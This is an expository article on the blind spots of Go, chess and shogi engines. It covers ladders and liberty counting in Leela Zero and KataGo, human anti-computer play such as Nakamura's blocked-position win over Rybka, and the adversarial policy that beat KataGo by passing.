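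Dave Sigaty, a 6-dan amateur in Tokyo, soon found a failure in a still later network, number 266. He let White start the working ladder and had Black answer with a ladder breaker in the upper right. Leela Zero's preferred reply was a nearby move that didn't restore the ladder. Only three of its 1.3 million visits went to the line in which Black runs. When Sigaty played Black's running move himself, White's estimated chances fell within about 2,000 visits. The search could therefore find the refutation easily once it examined that line, but the policy had kept it from doing so. A KataGo network with only 15 blocks handled the same position in 252 visits.

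### What the 40-block network computes

In 2023, researchers looked inside Leela Zero's 40-block network to find out how it distinguishes ladders that work from ladders that don't. They made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a single ladder breaker, and measured the probability that the policy, without search, gave to continuing the chase. The typical probability was 39.7% without the ladder breaker and 3.4% with it, so the network did distinguish working ladders from broken ones on these simple boards.

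The researchers then used *activation patching*. Each block of the network holds 256 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. They ran the network on the board without a ladder breaker, but replaced some of these numbers with those from the board that had one. If the policy's answer didn't change, the replaced numbers were unimportant to it. If the answer changed to the one for the other board, those numbers were enough to determine it.

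Replacing the values of a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the full effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. By the same measure, replacing channel 118's values would have lowered the typical probability of continuing the ladder from 39.7% to about 6%, although it changed only 1,805 numbers. The channel also responded about as early as information from the ladder breaker could have arrived, so the network was not slowly playing out the chase in its later blocks.

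This is much closer to the beginner's glance along the diagonal than to reading 41 moves. Channel 118 seems to signal whether something lies along the diagonal, while other parts of the network seem to determine whether that matters. It did not detect ladders as such, because it looked almost the same when the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, although the policy's choice of move changed completely.

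What the network had learned was still less general than the human rule. Channel 118 handled ladders running in one direction, and the other three directions appeared to have similar channels, whereas a person who understands one direction understands all four. The number of steps already played makes no difference to a player who follows the diagonal, but the network judged ladders much less well when that number was unusually small or large, so the researchers used only two starting lengths. They suspected that long ladders were rare in the training games because players almost never play them out.

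They were less able to explain how the channel gets its information. They identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help form it, but these accounted for only about 40% of its effect. The network clearly had a usable signal for ladder breakers, at least on simple boards. It remains uncertain whether the network calculates that signal with one general method or many overlapping shortcuts.

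### KataGo's ladder input

Wu handled ladders more directly in KataGo. A hand-written routine works out the ladders on the board and gives the results to the network as four extra grids of input. Three of them mark the stones that a ladder could capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago. The fourth marks the moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder. KataGo recomputes these grids for each position its network evaluates, so the network also has this information deep inside a variation, where Leela Zero had the most trouble. That probably explains KataGo's quick success in Sigaty's position.

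It is harder to say how much playing strength this adds. Wu trained one version for about two days without two small endgame adjustments or any of KataGo's Go-specific inputs, which also include liberty counts and areas that are certain to survive. This version reached 1,168 Elo, compared with 1,329 for the full program, which would be expected to score about 72% against it. Reaching the same strength without these aids took about 1.55 times as much training. Because Wu removed them all together, the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from ladders.

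Wang and colleagues describe the ladder problem as solved in KataGo, which is fair for ordinary ladders. But a network can still misplay a ladder even when its inputs include the correct result. In the earlier experiments with human games, a network with ladder inputs handled most ladders correctly but sometimes failed to capture stones it could have caught, or kept running when escape was impossible. Professionals rarely get into such situations, so the games probably contained few examples of how to play them.

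In December 2021, sunshower's *KataGo Ladder Blindness* reported a more difficult case from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo chose a losing move because it expected a ladder a few moves later to work. The highest-rated 40-block network of the time still preferred that move after more than 500,000 visits. An older KataGo network had no trouble with the position, and sunshower wondered whether further training was introducing new blind spots.

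KataGo's developer replied that the network was misreading a deep tactic that breaks the ladder, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot". He offered to see whether the position would be useful in training. It is a blind spot under the definition used here, because a strong engine chose a losing move at a stated search budget. But it isn't a concept gap, because working out the tactic takes calculation that the rule of six can't replace. An input showing whether a ladder works on the current board may also be little help when the opponent can change that board with a forcing move.

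The older network's success on one position is not enough to show that training made KataGo worse at ladders. Two networks can differ on a single position because one policy happens to assign a slightly higher probability to a critical move. Testing both networks on several hundred ladders with similar tactics would show whether the newer one was worse in general.

### Networks that have to learn ladders themselves

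KataGo's input makes its results a poor guide to what networks can learn without help. Researchers have measured this more directly with *probes*, small classifiers trained to extract a particular piece of information from a network's internal values. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used probes on two Go networks to predict which Go terms would appear in human comments on a position. Of four terms for board patterns, "ladder" was by far the hardest to predict. It was easier to predict from the network trained by reinforcement learning than from the one trained to imitate human moves, which often played ladders incorrectly. But comments are an indirect measure, since a commentator can mention a ladder that is only a threat or ignore one that is obvious.

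In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong amateurs, one fully convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks. They then froze both networks and trained a probe on each to predict whether the stones in a ladder would escape. Half of the ladders in their collection ended in escape and half in capture.

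On 166,500 test ladders, the probe was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Answers too close to the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so the 59.15% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. If the probe had been unsure about a fifth of the ladders, for example, it would have been right on about 74% of the rest.

The comparison supports the idea that transformers make distant information easier to use, but it doesn't show that convolutional networks can't learn ladders. The small networks of 2017–18 learned them well when trained on them directly. Ju and colleagues trained only the probe on ladders, so the scores reflect what each network had learned from human games, where players would have avoided many of the ladders that fail.

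The mixed network's remaining 20% of errors are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the ladders were. Some positions from real games have several stones in the ladder's path, and the simple rule may not settle those. Sorting the test ladders by whether the rule gives the right answer would separate errors on simple ladders from errors on complicated ones. A network could have something like the beginner's rule if it failed mainly on the complicated ladders, but not if it failed just as often on the simple ones.

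These networks are also small and learned from human games. KataGo's transformer networks of 2026 learn from self-play on a far larger scale and may do much better. Testing them fairly would require training a version without the ladder input. Blanking the input in a finished network would cause errors, but possibly only because the network had come to rely on it.

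## Large Go groups whose liberties are miscounted

Leela Zero, whose later versions were stronger than any human player, sometimes failed to detect that a large group had only one liberty left and could be captured on the next move. Unlike reading a ladder, counting a group's liberties requires no lookahead. A beginner can do it, and a short program does it without error.

### Counting exactly

Under Howard Landman's definition of a liberty, an empty point that touches three of a group's stones still counts only once. An exact count takes three steps:

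1. Start at any stone in the group and mark it as seen.
2. Look at the points next to that stone. Mark and count every empty point that has no mark yet. Mark every unmarked stone of the same colour and add it to a list.
3. Take the next stone from the list and repeat step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

Suppose Black has stones on C3, C4, D4, E4 and E3, which form an arch over D3, and there are no other stones nearby.

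| Stone | Empty points next to it | Not counted before | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | B3, C2, D3 | B3, C2, D3 | 3 |
| C4 | B4, C5 | B4, C5 | 5 |
| D4 | D3, D5 | D5 | 6 |
| E4 | E5, F4 | E5, F4 | 8 |
| E3 | D3, E2, F3 | E2, F3 | 10 |

The group has ten liberties. Without the marks, the second column would add up to twelve, because D3 appears three times. That mistake is harmless here, but if White occupied the nine liberties outside the arch, only D3 would be left. The group would then be in atari, and White could capture all five stones by playing at D3. Without the marks, the count would still be three, which would make the group look safe for the moment.

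The procedure for counting liberties works for groups of any shape and size, and the effort grows only in proportion to the number of stones. If an engine misjudges large groups because it lacks such a rule, the error is a good candidate for a concept gap.

### Why local layers struggle with long groups

A program that counts liberties repeats the same step until it has covered the whole group. A convolutional network has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so to follow a chain of stones it would have to learn again in every layer how to pass the count to the next stone.

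The network doesn't need a general method of counting liberties for compact groups. The whole arch and its liberties fit inside a square five points wide, so information from all of them can reach the middle in two layers. Similar shapes also appear in many games, so the network can learn their value from those examples.

To count the liberties of a long group, a network has to pass information along the chain of stones. In an extreme case, a chain that wound back and forth along every second line of the board could contain 199 stones. Passing information from one end to the other would take well over a hundred layers, and Leela Zero's largest network had about 80. Real groups are much shorter, and a 20-block network could in principle follow a chain of about 40 stones. But it would also have to combine the counts from several branches, avoid counting shared points twice and keep neighbouring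 groups separate. Pooling information from the whole board, as KataGo does, doesn't solve this by itself, because it mixes all the groups together.

Wu described this limit in March 2019 in Pippen's forum thread *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, writing that networks have trouble counting liberties only for large groups, which are often shaped like a sea urchin. Local layers may not fully explain the problem, because *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a transformer-based engine was also vulnerable to the later attack on groups that form closed loops.

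### Atari blindness in Leela Zero

Leela Zero's developers and users recorded such failures in issue 877 on the project's public tracker. In some positions, the network failed to detect that a large group was already in atari, and in others, that a particular move would put the group in atari. The second error can lead an engine to fill one of its own group's last two liberties.

Search may fail to correct this error even though the capture is only one move away. If the network evaluates the group as safe, its policy is likely to assign a low probability to playing on the last liberty, and the search may not try that move for thousands of visits. The error then resembles a horizon effect, except that the missed move is immediately available instead of too far ahead.

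Players called the problem "atari blindness". Pippen asked why Leela Zero could show a winning chance above 80% for a move it didn't recommend. Uberdude advised playing the move and letting the engine search the new position to about 4,000 visits, and expected the 80% to drop quickly. He added that Leela Zero could show superhuman instinct after 10 playouts in one position but miss an atari that even a near-beginner would usually see after more than 100 playouts in another.

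A larger search did not always help. *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a forum thread from February 2019, concerns a two-stone handicap game between Leela Zero's network 203 and another engine, PhoenixGo. Leela Zero put its winning chances as high as 90% but did not account for the danger of filling its own liberty. White could put some black stones in atari, but after Black answered, White would need another move to stop Black from using a dead stone. Leela Zero still did not account for this when a user raised the search to 10,000 playouts.

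If the user's reading was right, that case is a blind spot, but it is weaker evidence about counting because the user described a short tactical sequence and did not mention a large group. Bill Spight's explanation was unrelated to group size. He thought Leela Zero lacked a concept of forcing moves, so it valued the atari for what White would gain if Black ignored it. Another contributor thought the engine had read the sequence but gave it little weight because it expected to win anyway. Playing Black's follow-up and checking whether the 90% fell would have tested that idea.

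In Pippen's thread, moha instead attributed atari blindness in general to a specific defect in how Leela Zero learned about some ataris and about which moves are legal, and doubted that ELF OpenGo would have considered the move in question. Such a defect could explain some individual failures, but it is a less convincing explanation for those involving long groups, because a separately developed engine had trouble with such groups too.

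In February 2018, Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone, told other developers that his 20-layer network still had difficulty with very long chains of stones, even with 3,200 evaluations per move. He planned to make the next network twice as deep. The discussion is preserved in a reply (Álvaro, 2018).

### Giving the network the count

A program can count liberties exactly, so a developer can give the count to the network as an input. KataGo does this with three grids, which mark the stones of groups with one, two or three liberties. For groups with more than three, the network has to estimate the count itself.

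Wu wrote in Pippen's thread that, as far as he could tell, this input made blind spots for liberty shortages "go away entirely". Leela Zero's developers could have done the same, but they chose to follow AlphaGo Zero in leaving out hand-made features, among which they counted liberty totals. Leela Zero's atari blindness therefore resulted partly from a decision about what the project was for.

The errors disappeared in KataGo, which receives the correct number of liberties as an input. This suggests that Leela Zero made them because it lacked an accurate count. If it had instead underestimated the harm of losing a large group, the correct count would not have helped. But Wu gave no test positions or error rates, and KataGo differs from Leela Zero in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would train two networks that differ only in this input and test both on the positions in issue 877.

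Coulom was less impressed by the remedy, saying in the discussion that Álvaro quotes that liberty counts and group sizes help but solve "only a small part of the problem". His example was the *capturing race*, in which two groups surround each other and each side tries to capture first. The result depends on more than the two liberty counts, because some liberties lie between the groups and belong to both, and a player sometimes has to make a preparatory move before filling a liberty.

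The two programmers' views were compatible. Wu claimed only that plain liberty shortages stopped being a problem, and he warned that an engine could still misjudge tactics and the safety of groups. In one KataGo self-play game, Black made this kind of error on move 173, missing a chance to kill a large white group. When a forum user analysed the position, KataGo put White 30 to 50 points ahead until the user played the game out. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, which describes training KataGo on a famously difficult Go problem, also mentions large-scale fights as a known weakness of superhuman programs.

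In the same thread, Wu reported that his ladder input made the engine worse at rare positions in which a player should chase a ladder that doesn't work. He did not report a similar problem with the liberty-count input.

### Chain pooling

Another approach leaves the counting to the network but makes it easier for information to travel within a group. In *Neural nets for Go*, Wu (2017) pointed other programmers to *chain pooling*, an idea he had found in a project named GoCNN. A chain-pooling layer takes the largest value among the stones in a connected group and gives it to every stone in the group. Wu suggested that adding the values might also be useful.

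If one end of a 40-stone chain touches an important empty point, ordinary layers need about 40 steps to carry information about that point to the other end, while chain pooling needs one. The program that runs the network works out which stones are connected, so the network no longer has to learn that part of the procedure.

Wu thought it would then become easy for the network to count liberties. Adding up values is not quite enough for the arch, because three stones touch D3 and the sum counts that point three times. A local layer could correct for this if it could detect that all three stones belonged to the same group, but it couldn't detect that from the area around D3 if the arch's legs were 15 stones long.

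Taking the largest value across a group can detect an atari exactly. If the points of the board are numbered from 1 to 361, each stone can hold the highest and lowest numbers among the empty points next to it. Pooling then finds the highest and lowest numbers for the whole group, which has exactly one liberty if the two are the same. A network with chain pooling could therefore represent this rule, although training would not necessarily lead it to do so.

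In the following months, Wu tested chain pooling on small networks trained to predict human players' moves. Some of the tests involved *eyes*, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The ordinary five-block network found the move that made a second eye when it was nearby, but missed it when it was too far along the group. With chain pooling, the network found the move at any distance, as long as the stones were solidly connected. It also did better in large capturing races and when a group running out of liberties needed a distant defensive move.

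These improvements did not make the program stronger overall. With one small chain-pooling block, the network won 292 of 600 games against the version without it, which is consistent with anything from a loss of about 37 Elo to a gain of about 19. The network also became slightly worse at predicting human moves. With two larger blocks, its predictions improved slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computing time. Coulom had also tried the idea, but it made his network about half as fast, and he preferred to use the time for twice as many layers.

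By February 2018, Wu preferred dilated convolutions, in which a layer reads points two or three spaces away instead of adjacent ones. They carry information further per layer and, unlike chain pooling, also help when a group consists of several loosely connected pieces. Networks with them again found distant moves that ordinary ones missed. In later matches they gained about 20 to 25 Elo, which Wu considered no larger than the difference between two training runs of the same network. They also slowed the network somewhat. A fortress detector in chess involves much the same trade-off between handling special positions and running fast.

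### Heuristics on top of heuristics

Wu explained the problem most fully in 2023, in a comment under the study of how Leela Zero's 40-block network reads ladders. He cited issue 877 as a sign that the networks had not learned a general and correct method of counting liberties. He wrote that they instead learn "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics", which work almost all the time but leave many odd combinations uncovered. Those combinations occur too rarely in training for it to correct the errors.

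His evidence for this was a collection of failures. These show that the method isn't correct in every case, but a general method with limited reach would also fail on large groups. The ladder study had not tested liberty counting, and two of its contributors had done only preliminary work on how the network rescues stones from atari.

The pattern of errors could distinguish the two explanations. A researcher could take a chain in atari, lengthen it one stone at a time, and pair each version with a copy that has an extra liberty at the far end. If the network has a general method of limited reach, it should tell the two versions apart up to a certain length and fail beyond it. If it relies on a patchwork of heuristics, it might succeed on a straight chain of 30 stones and fail on a chain of 20 that bends twice.

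In the same comment, Wu gave a reason not to expect exact counting. Strong players care less about the number of liberties than about what he called "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. If a group has two liberties, one of them inside an eye, the opponent has to fill the other one first, but a stone there could be captured at once unless the opponent first plays a connecting move. Capturing the group therefore takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group is in the fight.

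The positions in issue 877 are good evidence that atari blindness is a real error. When a group has one liberty left, the opponent needs one move to capture it, so its literal and fighting liberty counts agree, except in rare cases where the rule against repeating a position forbids the capture. When the two counts differ, a wrong literal count may not be a serious fault, because a network trained to win games may have learned to estimate fighting liberties instead.

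Wu recommended that researchers study eyes before liberties. A network only has to count eyes up to two, and a group with two is safe whatever surrounds it, so a miscount should be easier to recognise. In 2018 he had told Coulom that long groups caused trouble with eyes as well as with liberties.

### What was known before 2022

Programmers had publicly described the weakness in Crazy Stone and Leela Zero by March 2019. They knew it affected large groups much more than small ones and extended to eyes and capturing races. Wu had reported that liberty inputs removed the plain atari errors.

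KataGo's developer also knew of a more specific problem. *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread that followed the first automated attack in 2022, quotes him as saying that he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and that both had "tons of trouble" with groups that form a closed loop. He was recalling this after the attack and gave no positions or numbers, but it means that he had found the weakness by hand before a program learned to exploit it.

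None of these earlier reports measured how often the errors occurred or showed that an opponent could deliberately create such a position against an engine using a large search. The failures users posted came mostly from ordinary games and analysis. KataGo also appeared better protected than Leela Zero because of its liberty inputs, but Wu's 2019 assurance covered only shortages of liberties, not mistakes about whether a large group was alive.

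## Weaknesses that humans exploited in real games

Finding a position that an engine misjudges is easier than getting the engine to play into it. A blind spot is *reachable* if an opponent can bring it about in a game while the engine chooses its own moves. Engines fail badly on the Penrose position, but White has no obvious way to make one lock its own queen and rooks in a corner.

An opponent can seldom lead an engine into a position it underrates, because the engine avoids positions it scores as bad for itself. Positions it overrates are easier to reach because the engine steers toward them. A blocked position in which the engine is ahead in material is therefore a good trap, since the engine will help to create it. Even a reachable trap is of limited use if it works only once, or if it lets the opponent draw but not win.

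*Anti-computer play* means choosing moves because they are awkward for a computer, even if they would be dubious against a human. The usual advice in the 1990s and early 2000s was to play quietly for an advantage that would appear only beyond the engine's search depth. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games this way against Deep Fritz 7 in Bahrain in 2002. He lost another after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which suited an engine that defends by calculation. The match ended 4–4.

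Other players chose strange openings to take a program out of its book, a stored library of opening moves. Garry Kasparov tried this against Deep Blue in 1997, and it backfired. The retired shogi champion Kunio Yonenaga opened with an odd king move in two games against the program Bonkras, in 2011 and 2012, and lost both. An unusual opening takes away the program's book but doesn't lead to a kind of position the program misjudges.

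### Nakamura and the blocked position

In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura was playing very fast games against a computer on the Internet Chess Club, according to a reader of Dana Mackenzie's chess blog. He would give up material to block the position, then draw under the fifty-move rule while a piece or two down. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) gives the ratings as 3600 for the computer and 3300 for Nakamura. With that gap, Nakamura should have scored about 15% on average, so a draw was a very good result.

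Nakamura also beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in a game that gave each side three minutes in total. The accounts give no exact date. The fullest is Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Copeland watched these contests live but calls his memory of them "slightly shaky". *Rybka vs Nakamura* (Coleman, 2022) also attributes the win to a flaw in the engine.

Nakamura, playing Black, let Rybka gain space by advancing its pawns until the position was completely blocked. He then gave up each of his rooks for a bishop or knight. By the usual piece values, this put Rybka about four pawns ahead, but it had no way to break through. As the fifty-move draw approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to open the position, which Copeland calls a serious error. Rybka could still have held a fortress of its own, but it was very short of time and missed it. Nakamura opened a way in, promoted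 most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and checkmated Rybka on move 271.

The pawn push shows how a wrong score can turn a drawn position into a lost one. The scores below are invented, but they reflect how an alpha-beta engine treats the fifty-move rule.

| Rybka's choice | Score while the draw is beyond the search | Score once the search reaches the draw | What it really leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
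| Another quiet move | +4 | 0 | A draw |
| A pawn push that opens the position | +2 | +2 | A draw at best, with winning chances only for Black |

For most of the game, the quiet move has the higher score, and Rybka moves its pieces back and forth. Once the draw is close enough for the search to include it, the quiet move's score falls to its correct value of 0. The pawn push restarts the fifty-move count, so it keeps its false score of +2 and Rybka chooses it. Searching further ahead makes Rybka's play worse because it corrects only one of the two scores.

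Friedel expected the same overvaluation of material to be harmless in the Penrose position, where the engine plays the weaker side. In Nakamura's game, the engine had the stronger side and a safe draw, but it overvalued its material and so rated playing on above the draw.

With three minutes per player for a game of 271 moves, Rybka had an average of two-thirds of a second per move, so its search must have been shallow, especially near the end. That probably explains why it missed the fortress that would have saved it. A missing concept seems a likelier explanation for its trouble with the blocked position, because engines of that period misjudged such positions even with plenty of time.

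Mackenzie describes a game he played in 2004 against Fritz 7, set to a rating of 2400, with ten minutes for every 40 moves. He blundered and lost two rooks for minor pieces. Fritz, playing White, could have won by advancing its queenside pawns and bringing its rooks in along the open files. Instead, it traded off a useful bishop and then advanced its pawns on both sides of the board in the wrong order, which let Mackenzie block them. By move 45 the position was closed. Fritz made a pawn move on move 94, one move before a draw under the fifty-move rule, and another on move 142. The game ended in a draw on move 192.

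Fritz 7 was winning and closed the position itself. Mackenzie had set no trap, so this game is good evidence that an engine can reach such positions in ordinary play. Fritz's evaluator evidently gave too little weight to keeping files open for its rooks, although its reduced playing strength may have made the mistake worse.

He later gave a position from move 136 to Fritz 9 at full strength. After 15 minutes, it still put White 2.6 pawns ahead. Mackenzie says any human player could see in 15 seconds that White had no way to open lines, but his postscript weakens this claim. He finds several ways for White to prepare a rook sacrifice on b4, answers most of them, and leaves open whether the position is a draw or a win. Fritz's score therefore can't count as a proven blind spot, but the 15-minute analysis does show that the high score was not simply a product of fast play.

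The games suggest that the engines lacked a rule about blocked positions, the same rule that settles the Penrose position. The shortage of time helped Nakamura turn a draw into a win.

### The bishop that did not promote

The Denō-sen was a series of matches between professional shogi players and computer programs. On 21 March 2015, Takuya Nagase, a professional of the sixth dan, beat the program Selene because it did not recognise a legal move.

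In shogi, a piece that moves into the farthest three rows of the board may promote. A promoted bishop keeps its diagonal moves and can also step one square forwards, backwards or sideways, so players nearly always promote it, though they don't have to. Kindai University's *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成*, a set of lecture slides on programming games to follow their rules, describes a game in which the program Selene put a pawn in front of its rook. Its opponent, Nagase, took the pawn with his bishop, giving check, but didn't promote the bishop. Selene could not process the move. It placed a silver general elsewhere on the board and left its king in check, which is illegal and loses the game.

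A program that leaves out non-promoting moves can miss the right move, even though the promoted piece is stronger. The slides give two professional games in which declining to promote was the right choice. Both depend on a rule that forbids giving checkmate by dropping a pawn (placing a previously captured pawn on the board).

Koji Tanigawa used the rule in attack against Yasuharu Oyama in July 1983. He moved his bishop without promoting it and, six moves later, dropped a pawn with check. If he had promoted the bishop, the drop would have been checkmate and therefore illegal. The unpromoted bishop left the king an escape, so the drop was legal.

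In July 2008, Sugimoto used the same rule in defence against Akira Watanabe. He captured a lance with his bishop and didn't promote. Watanabe would have liked to drop a pawn next to the bishop, but this was illegal because it would have been checkmate. If the bishop had been promoted, it could have captured the pawn, so the drop would have been legal and Watanabe could have recaptured and won the bishop.

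Selene failed because the move was missing from the set of moves that the program could generate. The evaluator was not at fault, and a deeper search would not have helped, because the search covers only those moves. The trap was also relatively easy to reach, because it required only a position in which a bishop could give check as it entered the promotion zone.

Strictly speaking, this is a concept gap under the definition used here, but Selene was missing a rule of shogi, which a programmer could presumably add with a small correction. It would be hard to tell such a bug from a deeper failure of judgment by watching Selene's moves, without looking at the program.

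### Lee Sedol's move 78

In March 2016, Lee Sedol won only the fourth of his five games against AlphaGo. The turning point was move 78, his unexpected play in the centre of the board. AlphaGo did not answer it properly and kept playing poorly for some time.

A Monte Carlo search can neglect a strong move to which the policy assigns a low probability, and it may be too late to recover once the opponent plays it. AlphaGo's error therefore looks more like a limit of its guided search than a missing rule, and no simple principle that a club player could state would have identified the right move.

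Unlike Nakamura, Lee could not practise against a copy of his opponent, AlphaGo, before the match. He found the move during the game by reading the position. He exploited the weakness to win that game, but he had no repeatable method, and AlphaGo won the last game. One game can't show whether the error would recur in similar positions.

### Mirror Go

One anti-computer method in Go, *mirror Go*, needs almost no reading. White answers every black move with the move opposite it through the centre of the board, so if Black plays D4, White plays Q16. If White could keep this up until the end, every point that Black held would have a white counterpart, except for the centre point, K10. Black would lead by 181 to 180, counting stones and surrounded points together, but with 7.5 points of compensation White would win by 6.5.

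Black can break the symmetry near the centre. If two groups that mirror each other meet there in a capturing race, they have the same number of liberties, and Black captures first because White's copied moves are always one move behind. Black can also play at K10, which has no opposite point, when a stone there helps in a fight.

A person who notices that the opponent is copying their moves can plan for this from the start. An ordinary engine does not, because it chooses each move on the assumption that the opponent will look for the best reply. It may let the symmetry continue for a long time. Self-play probably produces few such games for a network to train on, since two copies of an engine that each look for good moves are unlikely to mirror each other for a hundred moves.

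Humans still win only occasionally this way. Fights tend to reach the centre eventually, even if the engine isn't aiming for them, and a copied move can then lose a large group at once. White has to stop copying before that happens and play the rest of the game against a much stronger opponent. The method works only if copying has already given White a lead that White can keep until the end.

It is also doubtful that mirror Go exposes a blind spot. An engine can evaluate every position correctly and still fail to exploit an opponent who copies its moves. To exploit the copying, it would have to predict how this particular opponent will play, which doesn't affect a position's true value.

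### How players prepared

Nakamura's great advantage was that he could play the same engine repeatedly. Copeland recalls that Nakamura and another grandmaster, Rustemov, first managed to draw by closing the position, then found better strategies by trial and error. The engine could not learn between games, so it kept making the same strategic mistakes. One of Mackenzie's readers reported that Nakamura played these games because he liked the practice in locking positions, not for rating points.

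Preparation works best when the engine's replies are predictable. Suppose a trap needs eight particular replies in a row. If the engine always gives the same reply in the same position, a player who has found the sequence at home can repeat it in the match. If it gives the expected reply only 90% of the time at each step, the whole sequence will occur in about 43% of games (0.9^8).

Nakamura's method relied only on the engine's general tendency to take space and accept material, so the engine could vary its replies a great deal and still end up in a blocked position. A trap based on a tendency of the evaluator is harder to avoid than one based on a memorised sequence, and slightly randomising the engine's moves would do little to prevent it.

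For the 2014 Denō-sen, the organisers allowed no changes to the programs after the qualifying tournament in November 2013, and the professionals trained with those versions before the games in March and April. The computers still won four of the five games, so practice against the same version did not guarantee that even a professional with a strong reason to look would find a weakness.

The professional Kohei Funae lost to the program Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version that December. Practice may have helped him, but one loss and one win could easily be due to chance.

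Players also learned from watching each other. Nakamura's games were public, and people discussed them on the server and on blogs. But knowing the idea was not enough to use it. The reader who told Mackenzie about the games had watched several of them and still had "no idea of how he did it", because everything happened so fast. To succeed, a player had to build the wall while under attack from an engine that was very strong tactically, then make at least 50 safe moves behind it in about a minute.

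### What hand search could not do

None of these accounts gives a win rate. Nakamura's victory became famous because it was extraordinary, and people had less reason to record the games in which his wall collapsed. Even with only a 1% chance of beating the engine in each game, he would have had a 63% chance of winning at least once in 100 games. The surviving game proves that Rybka could lose because of this weakness, but it provides little evidence of how often that would happen.

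Even a complete record of a short match would give only a rough estimate of a player's true chance of winning. For a player who wins three games out of five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Wang and colleagues measured one of their results over 1,052 games, which narrows the uncertainty to about one percentage point either way. If each game took up to six minutes, as Nakamura's did, a person could need about 105 hours of continuous play to complete that many.

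Human players could also test only a small part of the possible weaknesses. Studying one kind of pawn wall teaches a player little about other walls, and nothing about what happens when one pawn stands a square further back. Testing those differences requires many similar positions and a fixed amount of search, but a competitive player has little reason to continue once the trap works.

Human search was limited mainly because players had to suspect a weakness before they could look for it. Nakamura blocked positions because strong players already knew that engines overvalue material in them. Without that idea, he would have had little reason to give up two rooks and shuffle his pieces for 200 moves. KataGo's developer had noticed that other engines misjudged closed loops of stones, but he didn't report a way to use this to beat a strong engine. Human experts later beat KataGo by surrounding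 such loops, after learning the method from a trained program.

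## What automated search found

In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses. Their one clue from hand search was a board devised by Michael Dennis, a member of the team, that KataGo misplayed. It was apparently the board with the simple winning rule described earlier, and it was unlikely to come up in a real game. The new program had to start from an empty board and win with legal moves while KataGo chose its own replies, so any weakness it exploited could arise in a real game.

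An *adversarial policy* is a program that learns to beat one fixed opponent, the *victim*. Its training does not reward good play against other opponents.

### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learns from games against itself. Wang and colleagues replaced one of the two sides with a fixed, fully trained KataGo network, an arrangement they call *victim-play*. The other side, the adversary, began with random weights and learned only from positions where it was to move. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and use the output, as anyone who runs a copy of an engine can, but it had no access to KataGo's weights.

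The main change was in the adversary's search, which samples each of the opponent's replies from the move probabilities given by the victim's policy head. An ordinary Monte Carlo search predicts those replies with its own network and, as visits build up, concentrates on the ones that are best for the opponent, so it rejects a trap that has a good answer.

Suppose a trap fails against one defensive move and wins against everything else, and KataGo's policy gives that move a probability of 5%. An ordinary search would eventually score the trap near zero, because a good opponent would defend. The adversary's search would give it about a 95% chance of success.

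On its own turns, the adversary uses nearly the same selection formula as KataGo, but its averages leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move, since its network never trained on those. Drawing the victim's replies from its policy models KataGo perfectly when KataGo doesn't search, but underestimates it when it does. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. That version is more accurate, but it needs more computation as the victim's number of visits grows, so they trained with the version that draws replies from the policy.

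An adversary that started with random settings would lose nearly every game against a strong KataGo and learn little. The team therefore trained it on a *curriculum*, a series of progressively stronger victims. The KataGo project publishes networks from all stages of its training, so the adversary started against an early one and moved on when it won more than half of its games. The curriculum for the second of the team's two attacks had 28 stages. The last 17 used the same strong network, with search increasing from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary's network also had KataGo's extra outputs, such as the predicted owner of each point, so it could learn even from lost games.

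A better Go player could also beat KataGo without revealing any particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked the compute used to train their adversary and checked whether it lost to players KataGo would beat.

### A win by passing

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands. Under these rules an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so one dead stone left on the board can cancel many points. The version that Wang and colleagues used first removes stones enclosed by unconditionally alive groups, but the groups around KataGo's areas often did not yet meet that condition.

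The first adversary, called the *pass-adversary*, took one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest well-tested KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Wang and colleagues consider KataGo without search comparable to one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

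In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points. But the adversary's next pass would end the game, and KataGo would lose by an average of 86 points.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected that people don't normally score a game this way and that KataGo wins these games by any realistic judgment. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and was set to use them in the match. They had also switched off the options that make it pass early to suit human opponents.

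KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by, but the weakness disappeared once it used 32 visits per move, enough to search the moves that follow a pass. An older KataGo network was even more vulnerable. Without search, it lost every game to a script that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win.

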